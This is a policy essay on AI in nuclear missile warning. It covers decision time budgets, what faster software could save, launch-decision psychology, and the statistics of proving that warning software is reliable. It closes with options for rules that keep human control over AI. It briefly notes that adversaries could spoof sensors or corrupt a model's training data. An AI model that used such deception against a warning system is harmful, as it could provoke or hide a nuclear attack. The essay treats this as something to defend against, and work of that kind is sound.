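*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) gives times for the American warning chain. Satellites detect a launch almost instantly, and the president could hear about it within minutes if the warning teams are confident enough. Radar would pick up an intercontinental missile about 10 minutes after launch, depending on where the missile came from. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the Pentagon's command centre turns the emergency conference into a formal decision conference, where the president can choose an option and authenticate the order.

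A president who wants to save the land-based missiles must give the launch order well before the attack arrives. According to Lewis, the launch process takes two minutes for these missiles and 12 for those on submarines. After leaving its silo, a missile must also climb out of danger. A 1975 RAND report, described by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. The figure is old, but the United States still relies on Minuteman missiles.

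If the attacking missiles fly for 30 minutes, the president therefore has to decide by about minute 23. Subtracting the wait for the radar gives the time in which people can assess a confirmed warning, brief the president and reach a decision:

30 − 10 − 7 = 13 minutes

This sum may explain why the experts disagree. An estimate of 10 minutes for the president leaves three minutes for assessing the radar data and briefing, while six leaves seven, and two or three leaves 10 or 11. The experts may also have assumed different flight times or safety margins.

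A missile launched from a submarine close to shore leaves much less time. Blair (2007) gives 12 minutes as the shortest flight time, and the Congressional Research Service estimates about 15 minutes for submarine missiles. Marsh estimates that confirmation by a second sensor would take 5.5 to 9.5 minutes.

| Minutes after launch | Intercontinental missile | Submarine close to shore |
|---|---|---|
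| A satellite detects the launch | Almost at once | Almost at once |
| A second kind of sensor confirms it | About 10 | 5.5 to 9.5 |
| Last moment to decide, if the silo missiles are to escape | About 23 | 5 to 8 |
| The missile lands | About 30 | 12 to 15 |
| **Time available** | | |
| Between confirmation and the last moment | About 13 | 2.5 at best, otherwise none |
| For the president's own judgment | 2 to 10 | Probably none |

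In the worst case, the deadline for a decision passes 4.5 minutes before the second sensor can report, so no president could both follow the two-sensor rule and save the silo missiles.

A lone submarine might aim at Washington instead. The silos would survive, but the president might want to send an order before the missile landed. If the launch process takes two minutes, the president could wait until about minute 10 of a 12-minute flight to decide. That leaves 30 seconds to 4.5 minutes after confirmation, while staff would also be trying to get the president to safety.

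A president can gain time, possibly several minutes in the intercontinental case, by deciding before the radar data arrive. Knight-Boyle thinks severe pressure might lead a president to do this. But the president would then be acting on one kind of sensor, and in the earlier crisis example that meant only an even chance that the attack was real.

Hypersonic glide vehicles could shrink the budget further because they fly lower than ballistic missiles, so the curve of the Earth hides them from radar for longer. A ground radar has a line of sight to an object 1,000 km high from about 3,700 km away, but to one 50 km high from only about 800 km. A glider moving at 5 km per second takes nearly 10 minutes to cover the difference, and that delay would use up most of the 13 minutes in the budget. Russia already has such weapons, as General Guillot warned. Satellites can still detect the rocket that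 launches the glider, but a second confirmation in time would probably require new sensors in space.

### How much faster software could save

In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) argues that AI could reduce nuclear risk if it gave leaders more time to decide and de-escalate, but she also warns about false alarms. The time budget can be used to test how much time AI might give them.

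Faster software shortens only the data processing. It doesn't bring a missile into a radar's view sooner or make an American missile climb faster, and these two steps take up about 17 of the 30 minutes. If processing takes *p* minutes and new software is *s* times as fast, then:

time saved = *p* × (1 − 1/*s*)

The true value of *p* is secret. Suppose it is one minute, which is probably an overestimate for computers that already send data automatically. Software 10 times as fast would save 54 seconds, and infinitely fast software would save 60 seconds. A president who had six minutes would therefore have at most seven.

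Chambers, Warden and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (2019), a study for Congress at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. They wrote that in a large attack even perfect detection would provide "only additional seconds or minutes", because the missiles' flight time sets the limit. They suggested giving priority to reducing false alarms.

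Some of the time saved would also come too early to help the president. If software finishes with the satellite data 30 seconds sooner, the radar still can't detect the missile until about minute 10. Officers could use the extra half minute to question the satellite's ground station, but confirmation would come no earlier.

Software could save more time by replacing the officers' assessment. The published estimates imply that assessment and briefing take roughly three to 11 minutes, and a program that went straight from sensor data to a finished attack assessment might save several of those minutes. But people use that time to look for the program's mistakes, so the president would have longer to think about a warning that fewer people had checked.

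In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) call the hope of gaining time with AI an illusion. A high average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular alert is right. Learned models sometimes make mistakes no person would, and their reasoning is hard to follow, so someone has to check each alert. If AI saves one minute but its output takes two minutes to check, the decision-maker has lost a minute.

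This argument is strong, but "illusion" goes a little too far. Officers already check warnings from older software, so only the extra checking that AI requires counts against the time it saves. AI could also shorten the checking by pointing out contradictions between a display and the radars, like those that showed NORAD's 1979 attack warning was false.

AI could probably provide much more time before a launch than after one. Chambers and colleagues recommend looking for signs that an adversary is preparing to strike, such as unusual movements of its nuclear forces. A sign detected six hours before a launch would give advisers six hours to gather and consider their options. Analysts may read too much into ordinary activity, as the KGB did when it searched for signs of an American attack. Chambers and colleagues think this risk is manageable because such a warning would prompt planning, not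 a launch. That holds only if the adversary doesn't mistake the planning for preparation to attack.

### Who gets the time saved

Chambers and colleagues predicted that better sensors would give leaders more time to consult advisers and weigh options. This is plausible for a single warning, because the missile's flight time stays the same and any time saved on processing is left for the decision. Official statements are less clear. General Cotton's promise that AI would "accelerate" human decisions at Strategic Command could mean giving leaders more time or getting their answer sooner.

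The opposite prediction is that institutions will use up the time AI saves. More sensitive software may raise more alerts, as more sensitive sensors apparently did at NORAD between 1977 and 1983. Planners may add more options for the president to read. Commanders who know that an assessment can take two minutes may no longer accept one that takes five.

The history of launch on warning gives this prediction some support. According to the National Security Archive, a 1968 Strategic Air Command history suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles, which might otherwise prevent American missiles from launching. Under Carter and Reagan, planners built launching on warning or under attack into the nuclear war plan. Quick-firing missiles and warning satellites had made this new option possible, but presidents would have only minutes to decide whether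 to use it.

More recent evidence comes from conventional war. Amoroso and colleagues discuss reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on unnamed Israeli military sources, about AI systems that proposed bombing targets in Gaza. One source said output had risen from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Giving every target as much human attention as before would have taken about 730 times as many hours of review. Instead, sources described pressure to keep up and said superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. One reported spending about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male.

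Those reviewers were short of time because of their command, not an incoming missile. Amoroso and colleagues call this an "induced" scarcity of time, in contrast to the "inherent" scarcity of a missile warning. The pace of American strikes in Iran also suggests that armies tend to turn faster analysis into more action. Missile warning differs because no commander earns praise for finding more attacks. The Gaza reports are better evidence of how superiors can use up the time of lower-ranking staff than of what a president would do with an extra minute.

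### More options can mean more launches

If planners use the time saved to offer the president more options, they may also change the decision. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and three colleagues used survey experiments to test how nearly 3,000 Americans choose between nuclear strikes. Participants had to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon against Iran to save American troops.

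Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* explains one of the results: more people chose a strike that killed 100,000 civilians over no strike when they were also offered one that killed two million. The larger strike made the smaller one look moderate. Shops use the same effect when they put a bad deal next to the product they want to sell.

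Strategic Command can already design new strike options during a crisis, which it calls adaptive planning. AI could make this much faster. More options might help a president find a less destructive response, but the surveys suggest they could also lead someone to strike who would otherwise have chosen not to. The survey participants were ordinary Americans who did not face a president's time limit, so the size of the effect in a real crisis is unknown.

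### Seven minutes as president

The experiment closest to a real nuclear alarm is a virtual-reality simulation by Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute. They call it *The Nuclear Biscuit*, after the nickname for the card that carries the president's codes. Participants play the president. They learn that nuclear missiles are approaching and must decide whether to retaliate before the attack destroys the American land-based missiles.

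In the simulation, military advisers offer three retaliatory strikes, which would kill between five million and 45 million people, according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*. The simulation ends when a military aide shows the codes needed to order a launch, so participants never find out whether the attack was real. Most descriptions give a time limit of 15 minutes, but an interview with Weiner refers to seven minutes to decide. The longer figure probably covers the whole crisis and the shorter one only the decision.

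Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security, a partner in the project, says Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021. They recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington and ran one experiment and two controlled observations.

In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles reports that two-thirds of participants chose to launch, even after hearing that the warning was uncertain or might be false. ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, which reproduces a 2021 Guardian article, quotes Kütt as saying that most people had picked an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond". The two accounts don't quite match, since a third is more than "very few". Kütt was speaking while the research was still under way, so the final proportion may have been different. Public accounts don't give the number of participants, which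 makes either account hard to interpret.

Weiner said that participants felt pressure to decide although they wished they knew more. The study is therefore good evidence that intelligent people can order a nuclear strike despite serious doubts about the warning, but weaker evidence that the deadline caused their choice. Showing that would require a similar group with much more time, and the public accounts mention no such group. The options the advisers presented may have mattered as much as the deadline. Participants also knew that nobody would die, and a real president might be more cautious or more frightened.

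In a separate survey experiment by Weiner, more people declined to launch when "don't launch" was listed as an option than when they saw only different strikes. According to Scientific American, some people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties chose not to launch. People were free to refuse even when the option wasn't listed, but apparently many didn't think of it.

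Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people receive AI advice during a simulated nuclear alarm with a realistic deadline. The West Point experiment set tight deadlines but didn't compare hurried people with unhurried ones. Amoroso and colleagues rely on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people making fast judgments tend to build a story from the information in front of them and neglect what is missing. Under a deadline, a confident verdict on the screen could have the same effect as the advisers' menu.

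### Why a state that can wait has more time

Whether a government has to decide within minutes depends mainly on what it would lose by waiting. Suppose *p* is the probability that an attack is real, *V* is the value of the weapons that an early launch would save, and *H* is the harm of launching in response to a false alarm. Launching early is worthwhile only if *p* × *V* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means:

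*p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *V*)

Let *H* be 100. A state with many weapons safe at sea might value its silo missiles at 1, so its leader should be more than 99 percent sure before launching. A state that expected to lose its whole arsenal might set *V* at 100 and launch at anything above 50 percent. At the 66 percent probability of attack in the earlier crisis example, where two alarms shared a fault, the first leader should wait and the second would launch, although both have the same sensors and software. The formula leaves out the harm a launch would do even if the attack were real, which is another reason to wait.

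The United States resembles the first state. Chambers and colleagues explain that its submarines are very hard to find on patrol and that its bombers can leave their bases with enough warning. Only the land-based missiles can't move. If an adversary attacked a few of them, hundreds would remain, so the pressure to launch would be high only in a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed. The Congressional Research Service (2018) notes that a president could delay the response because bombers and submarines might survive.

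Successive American administrations have kept the ability to launch on warning while saying that they don't rely on it. But Blair wrote in 2007 that American and Russian command systems were both geared to launch on warning and that the procedure amounted to "going to war by checklist". Both descriptions can be true, because a president may have no need to launch early but still face a process designed to make doing so easy.

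Less is known about Russia and China today. Russia's 2024 doctrine mentions missile-launch data, which is consistent with a launch-on-warning option but doesn't show how readily Russia would use it. General Gebara described a Chinese shift towards launch on warning, which Western analysts also call early warning counterstrike. Chambers and colleagues judged in 2019 that China's forces could largely survive an attack, but noted that experts disagreed. If Chinese leaders doubt that their forces could survive, they have a reason to launch early and to want the fastest software available.

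Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, predicts that, in general, the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. Horowitz acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet, but the reasoning fits the time leaders have to decide. Faster processing might save a minute, while a leader who can wait for the first explosion doesn't have to decide within the missiles' flight time.

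Chambers and colleagues nevertheless oppose giving up the ability to launch quickly. They argue that Russia might be more optimistic about a first strike if it were certain that American missiles would stay in their silos. They also cite the Obama administration's worry that taking missiles off alert would tempt an adversary to attack before the United States could put them back on alert. This is a serious argument for keeping the option, but it doesn't support using it on an uncertain warning, because an adversary has to reckon with a possible launch even if the president would probably wait.

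The Carnegie Endowment's "decide under attack" proposal (2019) would let the president order a delayed response. This could help a president who fears being killed or cut off before giving an order. Waiting is safe only if the command system also survives. The United States keeps airborne command posts to help ensure that it does, but Chambers and colleagues warn that a president who thought the system was fragile might still feel pressure to launch.

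### A minimum time and a right to wait

A rule could guarantee officers a minimum time to examine the separate sensor readings, so that commanders can't take back the time that software saves. Suppose the minimum is three minutes after the second sensor reports. For an intercontinental missile, that leaves 10 of the 13 minutes for the briefing and the decision. For a submarine-launched missile aimed at the silos, three minutes is too long, because even the best case leaves only 2.5.

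The rule would have to state what happens when time runs out. If officers could shorten the check whenever a threat seemed urgent, they would shorten it in the cases where a false alarm is most dangerous. The safer default is to let the deadline pass and decide later with the surviving forces. Steps that protect people, such as moving the president to a shelter, needn't wait. An adversary who knew the minimum checking time might try to exploit it, but a government could show the exact figure to inspectors and otherwise keep it secret.

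American presidents already have the right to wait. Chambers and colleagues write that a president can always continue to gather information, and recommend that conference procedures not pressure the president to decide. But Weiner's survey suggests that people easily overlook an option that nobody mentions. Weiner wants advisers to present "don't launch" with the same visual and audio support as the strike options. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente propose putting "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page and in the same format.

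These words would be more useful if they were accompanied by some facts. A president considering a delay needs to know which forces would survive, how a later order would reach them, and when the next sensor reading is due. Software could prepare this information as easily as it prepares strike options. Lower-ranking officers need a similar right, so that they can report "not yet established" without the system or a superior treating their answer as a yes.

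An oversight requirement would have to guarantee people a minimum time to assess the separate sensor readings, even if software became faster. If there were not enough time before impact, the default would have to be to wait. The requirement would also have to place the option to wait beside every strike option, and show which forces would survive and how a later order could be given.

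## What tests can show about a system that must almost never fail

A president who can safely wait is less exposed to a false alarm, but a requirement also has to limit how often the software may raise one. Showing that the software meets this limit before anyone depends on it is much harder than setting the limit.

### Three hundred years without a false alarm

Suppose a government will accept one false high-confidence alarm per century. Marsh put NORAD's rate of serious false alarms in the late 1970s at about one a year, so this target is roughly 100 times stricter.

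If false alarms arrive at random, at an average of *r* a year, the probability of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). Statisticians usually want 95 percent confidence, so they look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *T*

By the rule of three, software that has run for 10 years without a false alarm could still have a true rate as high as 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. To bring the upper limit down to one per century, it would have to run for 300 years without a false alarm. If it raised one during the trial, the required time would grow to about 474 years.

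Drug regulators apply the same rule to side effects that nobody observed in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If none of 1,500 patients has a stroke, the risk of stroke could still be 1 in 500. The rule also works for missed launches, with the number of real launches in place of the number of years.

| Claim | Failure-free evidence needed |
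|---|---|
| Less than one false alarm a year | 3 years |
| Less than one false alarm a century | 300 years |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 real launches missed | 3,000 launches |
| Less than one accidental nuclear launch in 10 million years | 30 million years |

The American filter for false missile tracks discarded no real events in its trial, but the trial probably included only about 80. With 95 percent confidence, the upper limit on the share of real events it would discard is therefore about 3 ÷ 80, or almost 4 percent. A filter that discarded one real missile in 27 would have had a 5 percent chance of passing the same trial.

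Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar result by a different method in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. By their formula, someone who has no prior opinion of a program and watches it run for a certain time without failing should expect only a 50:50 chance that it will run that long again without failing. After 10 years without failure, the chance of getting through the next 100 is 9 percent. Someone with good reasons to trust the program could be more optimistic, but the trust would have to come mostly from those reasons and not from the test.

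### Why more testing doesn't solve the problem

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper also from 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. An engineer testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years. One false alarm per century is a much looser standard. It equals one failure in about 877,000 hours, which is in the range Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability.

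Testing extra copies of a missile warning system wouldn't help much. Three hundred computers that receive the same satellite data for a year will all make the same mistakes, so together they provide only one year of evidence.

Finding and fixing bugs also brings smaller and smaller gains, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

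Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives inputs slowly and a computer can test them quickly, engineers can test centuries of operation in a short trial. Missile warning might seem to qualify. At 6,500 potential missile events a month, 300 years would produce about 23 million events, and a computer testing ten a second would finish in 27 days.

But nobody has 300 years of recorded events. Replaying one year 300 times still gives one year of evidence, and someone has to know the right answer for each event. When Littlewood and Strigini revisited the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and the answers used to mark the system are correct.

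### What makes AI warning harder still

Lin points out that people can recognise a bad output only if they have ground truth to compare it with. Crews who sort rockets from fires usually learn soon afterwards which they saw, but they have no data from a real nuclear attack. A program that never reported a nuclear attack would therefore be right on all the real data, even though it would miss every attack.

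To test for missed attacks, engineers have to rely on test launches and simulations. Test launches provide real heat signatures and radar tracks, but states generally fire only a few missiles at a time, from known sites. A large attack could involve hundreds of missiles, decoys, jammed radars and lost satellites at once.

Simulations can include all of these, and the Defense Innovation Unit favours bidders who can generate synthetic data for its missile-threat software, as well as bidders who can check their models against representative test cases. Both are sensible, but the people who write a simulation decide what a simulated attack looks like. If every simulated missile brightens a little too smoothly, a model may learn to rely on that smoothness. It would score very well on new attacks from the same simulator but could still miss a real missile.

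A very realistic simulation can also cause a false alarm if it leaks into the live system, as NORAD's did in 1979. Lin concludes that recognising such a false alarm takes information from outside the sensor data, such as a notice that a test is under way.

Conditions also change. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure describes a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert it for another. A model tested over five quiet years would face different data after an adversary introduced a new missile or the Space Force replaced its satellites. A crisis would bring several changes at once, including more military launches, more jamming and perhaps the loss of some sensors. Even 300 years of peacetime testing would therefore not show how the software would behave in the first week of a war.

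The rule of three also assumes that failures happen by chance, but an adversary can cause one deliberately. The adversary might send misleading signals to a sensor (spoofing) or corrupt the data that a model receives or learns from. A state planning an attack would want the software to dismiss its missiles, and a third party might want to provoke a false alarm. In *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists lists exploitable software vulnerabilities among the hazards.

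Ten years without a failure is very weak evidence that an adversary cannot deceive the system, because an adversary who has found a weakness can wait to exploit it until it matters. A government should hire a team to attack its own system, but if the team fails, the government learns only that these people did not find a way in the time they had. Keeping the two sensor chains separate is probably better protection, since the adversary then has to deceive both.

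### How reliable the newest AI models are

Recent tests show that general-purpose AI models can score well on average and still answer inconsistently. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and all four variants in a group, their average fell to 86 percent.

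Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text. The test is somewhat harsher than it looks, because the researchers accepted an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong.

Models from different companies also fail on the same pictures. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models each tried 2,876 questions about images three times, and every model failed all three times on the same 16 percent of the questions. The share was 62 percent for counting questions. These figures date from before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, and may be out of date. They still suggest that a government can't assume a second model from another company will catch the first one's mistakes.

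The percentages don't transfer to missile warning. A purpose-built sensor model does one narrow job, using a fixed set of measurements, and is trained on many examples of that job. It will often give the same output for the same input, so repeating a test would reveal nothing new, but testing close variants can reveal errors. A model that correctly dismisses a burning fuel depot might classify it as a missile if the fire were 10 percent brighter, and engineers would find this out only by testing both cases.

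An average accuracy of 97 percent can also be far too low for the job, because a model handling 6,500 events a month would make about 195 mistakes. Kelly and colleagues' results apply more directly to general-purpose models that read images or write intelligence reports, like the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo.

### What engineers can still test

Past false alarms make good test cases because everyone now knows the right answer. One candidate is the alarm of October 1979, when a radar mistook an old rocket for a submarine's missile. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* identifies the radar as the one at Mount Hebo in Oregon. Engineers could replay that track, or reconstruct it if the recording is lost, and then vary it, for example by making the object fall more steeply or removing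 one of the other radars. Some of the cases have to stay hidden from the developers, since a model that has trained on an alarm will pass a test on it. The replays also need separate equipment, to avoid repeating NORAD's mistake of 1979.

New software can also run silently beside the old, receiving the same live data but sending its alerts only to a log. Engineers then investigate each case in which the two programs give different results. This works well for testing whether the software can tell rockets from harmless heat sources. If crews at Buckley see 10 missiles a shift and work two shifts a day, a year of silent running would include about 7,300 real launches. If the new software missed none, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 1 in 2,400, far below the 4 percent from the filter's trial. But a year without false high-confidence alarms would only put the upper limit on their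 rate at about three a year. Silent running also won't reveal a launch that both programs miss, unless someone checks the logs against another source.

Testing the software alone leaves out the people who use it. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the risk from an alarm system depends on its mix of false and missed alarms, its display and its operators' training. A program with fewer false alarms could therefore make the whole system worse if officers stopped checking it, as the experiments on automation bias suggest they might. A realistic test would start with recorded sensor data and end with what the commander tells the president.

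Every update weakens the evidence already collected. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except by running the repaired program for a long time. Retraining is a particular problem because it can change every weight in a model at once. The Defense Innovation Unit wants automated retraining for its missile-threat software. If the supplier retrained the model every month, no version would be in service for more than a month, and by the rule of three, a month without a false alarm is compatible with a rate of up to 36 a year.

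A rule could require each new version to pass all the replays and then run silently for a fixed period while crews kept using the old version. This would delay urgent repairs and leave crews with software that had not yet been updated for a new missile. An exception for emergencies is reasonable, as long as officers know the new version is largely untested and give its assessments less weight.

### A safety target borrowed from nuclear power

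Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose that nuclear-armed states keep the whole system's risk of an accidental launch, including the risk from human error, below 1 in 10 million per year. That would be extremely ambitious, since Barrett and colleagues' median estimate for inadvertent war between the United States and Russia was 0.9 percent a year, 90,000 times as high.

Their model is the regulation of civil nuclear power. American regulators used to prescribe particular safety features without calculating how likely each kind of accident was. A 1975 study of reactor safety began to calculate those probabilities, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led regulators to extend the work. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation.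 The operator could choose how to meet such a goal. The commission compares this to requiring that a parachute open above 5,000 feet without specifying a rip-cord or an automatic device.

Engineers estimate the risk with an event tree, which follows an initial error through each safeguard that might stop it. In Saltini and Pan's example, an AI system hallucinates a threat. Redundant systems may correct the data, or operators may check the source, and the danger is that both safeguards fail. The following tree adds the leader's decision and uses invented numbers.

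| Step | Assumed rate or probability | Failure-free tests that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The software reports an attack that isn't happening | 1 a year | 3 years of silent running |
| Automatic checks miss the error | 1 in 100 | 300 replays |
| Officers miss it too | 1 in 10 | 30 unannounced drills |
| The leader orders a launch | 1 in 100 | None possible |

Multiplying the four numbers gives 1 accidental launch in 100,000 years, which is still 100 times the proposed limit. The tree's advantage is that a few years of work can support most of its numbers, whereas testing the final figure directly would take 300,000 years without an accidental launch.

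Multiplying the probabilities that each step misses an error is valid only if each probability is for errors that got past the earlier steps. An error that gets past the automatic checks is probably more convincing than an average one, so officers might miss it six times in ten instead of one time in ten. The risk would then be six times as high, even though every drill had gone well.

Butler and Finelli show how large this effect can be. Suppose three programs vote once a second, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong on any vote. If their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong at some point in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If their errors are not independent, the chance could be as high as about 1 in 100. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared errors than independence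 would predict.

The last row of the tree, the probability that the leader launches on a false warning, matters most. With the other numbers unchanged, the system would meet the limit only if the leader launched on no more than 1 in 10,000 false warnings, which no experiment could demonstrate. A firm policy of waiting for the first nuclear explosion could lower this probability more than better software would, because a false warning would no longer be enough for a launch.

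Littlewood and Strigini discuss the same approach in other industries, where systems are designed so that no software has to be nearly perfect. British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more safety than that had to get it from separate protection.

### The objection that the numbers are false precision

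Nobody knows enough about nuclear warning to support a figure such as 1 in 10 million. Officials might still treat it as a measurement and use it to justify removing a safeguard. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses finding accidents very improbable are "so often wrong". In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from Britain's defence laboratory, Ashmore (2014) favours measuring reliability but concedes that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case.

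Some industries have avoided setting numerical limits on software errors. Littlewood and Strigini quote a civil aviation document that set none because no available method gave trustworthy results. Certifiers relied on good engineering practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that certifiers were in effect requiring a very low failure rate but accepting evidence that could not show the software achieved it.

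In the 2011 article, they answer the charge of false precision by arguing that uncertainty exists whether or not anyone calculates it. A calculation may show that nobody has good grounds for confidence in a system, which they call "a benefit, not a defect". They want engineers to state both the claimed failure rate and how confident they are in it. Saltini and Pan similarly accept that governments may be unable to quantify the risk, or may find it too high even at its lowest. They think the attempt would still have shown that a promise of human control was not enough.

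The reply is persuasive about calculation but weaker about targets. A government that has promised to stay below 1 in 10 million has a strong incentive to find assumptions that produce that answer, and it could easily find them in the leader's row of the event tree. It would be safer to set binding limits only where tests can support them. For example, three years of silent running without a false high-confidence alarm could support a limit of less than one such alarm a year. Officials could then use the figure for the whole system to compare designs and find the weakest safeguard. If they decide to use software that has not met a stricter limit, they should say openly that they are accepting the risk.

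An oversight rule would have to set separate limits for false alarms and missed launches, state the evidence and confidence needed for each, and require retesting the software and its operators after every update. If no feasible test could show that the software is reliable enough, the rule would have to forbid any launch decision that depends on the software's output.

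## Choosing the form of the rule and checking that it is kept

A government that decides to limit what its warning software may do must also choose a form for the rule. It could regulate only the launch decision, allow AI in warning under conditions, keep AI out of particular tasks, or change its nuclear posture so that a mistaken warning does less damage. It can combine these options, but they differ in how much they cover and in whether anyone could check compliance.

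*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what American practitioners would support. It reports a survey of 111 practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of these, 87 percent serve or have served in the US government. Only 42 chose to answer the nuclear weapons questions, so percentages from that part are rough. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists agree that it is safe, supported the survey.

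### Regulating only the final decision

In the survey, 96 percent of respondents said a human should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and most nuclear-armed states have promised this in some form. The rule is easy to explain, and states can accept it without revealing how their warning systems work.

Horowitz, who was a Pentagon official until 2024, suggests an agreement of this kind. Under it, countries could use AI to recognise patterns in early-warning data as long as a human remained in the loop for a launch. The agreement would rule out "dead hand" systems, which launch automatically once they detect an attack. Some of the survey's respondents were particularly worried that a weaker state might build such a system with AI and that it might malfunction.

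The rule's main weakness is that it doesn't cover the information the human receives. It also mostly forbids something that governments don't want to do. Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide whether to launch. The states most likely to be tempted to do so are those that fear an attack would kill their leaders before they could respond, and Horowitz expects these states to be less willing to sign.

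Supporters can reply that a narrow promise is a start. Su and colleagues think the five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty already accept human control as an implicit norm, but that it is still worth asking them to confirm it. The United States wanted to include this promise in a 2023 declaration on military AI, but dropped it while seeking other states' support. Officials from states without nuclear weapons had objected in private that the promise might make nuclear use seem legitimate as long as a human ordered it.

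The reply is reasonable if governments later extend the promise to warning. The danger is that they will treat the promise as complete. An official asked about a new filter at a ground station can truthfully answer that a human still decides.

### Allowing AI in warning under conditions

Lin offers five principles for a government that wants to use AI in its nuclear forces. Humans remain the most important part of nuclear command and control. A government should assess AI together with its nuclear posture, because the same software is more dangerous in a state that launches on warning. It shouldn't rely on international agreements to limit AI, since nobody could verify compliance, but it can reduce the risks from its own AI through restraint. AI can also strengthen human control. For example, it could flag cases for a person to review in the Pentagon's continuous evaluation of people who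 work with nuclear weapons, which looks for signs of unreliability such as drug misuse or financial trouble.

Lin lists six signs that a use of AI is less risky, to help officials decide where restraint is needed. The table applies them to three tasks in missile warning. The ratings are rough judgments and are not Lin's.

| Sign of lower risk | Flagging a faulty sensor | Filtering out false tracks | Judging whether a launch is an attack |
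|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Mostly | No, if it discards a real missile | No |
| Companies do something similar | Yes | Partly | No |
| People have time to review the output | Usually | Only if someone keeps the discarded tracks | Minutes at most |
| Someone can compare the output with the truth | Yes | Yes, for ordinary launches | No |
| The system works without the AI | Yes | Yes, if the old filter stays available | Only if officers still practise the task |
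| Something else limits the harm of a failure | Yes | Yes, if another sensor would catch the missile | Only if the leader can wait |

Lin doesn't turn the signs into a score, because they measure different things, but says that a use with more of them is more likely to make sense. A drafter should be stricter, since a tool could show five of the six signs and still be unacceptable because nobody can check whether its answers are true. For anything that contributes to an attack assessment, the rule should require that people can check the AI's output and can work without the AI.

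Amoroso and colleagues start from the person who uses the software. They call their standard "extended meaningful human control", because it extends to decision-support systems an idea that diplomats developed for autonomous weapons. They adapted it from a 2021 position of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Under their standard, people must be able to do four things:

- judge whether what the AI reports is true;
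- form a considered and well-informed view of what it recommends;
- estimate the likely effects of acting on its output;
- filter its information and advice.

An officer who sees only "ballistic missile, confidence 0.95" can't do the first of these, so the officer's approval wouldn't count as control. Amoroso and colleagues explain that a person is there partly as a fail-safe, to catch the system's failures. To make this possible, they propose designing displays that slow people down at the most serious decisions, assigning responsibility for each stage from design to use, and training people to question the output instead of only learning the procedure.

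This standard is more useful to an inspector than the word "meaningful" alone, because a drill can test each ability. An inspector could show officers a false alert and see whether they have the means to discover that it is false. But people may be unable to form a considered view in the few minutes that a missile's flight leaves, and a display that slows them down helps only if the government has decided to let them miss the deadline.

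Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, adds two simpler conditions. Decision-makers should never depend on AI as their only source, and the warning system should still work if the AI fails. A command could test the second condition by regularly running exercises with the AI switched off. Without such practice, crews may forget how to use the manual backup.

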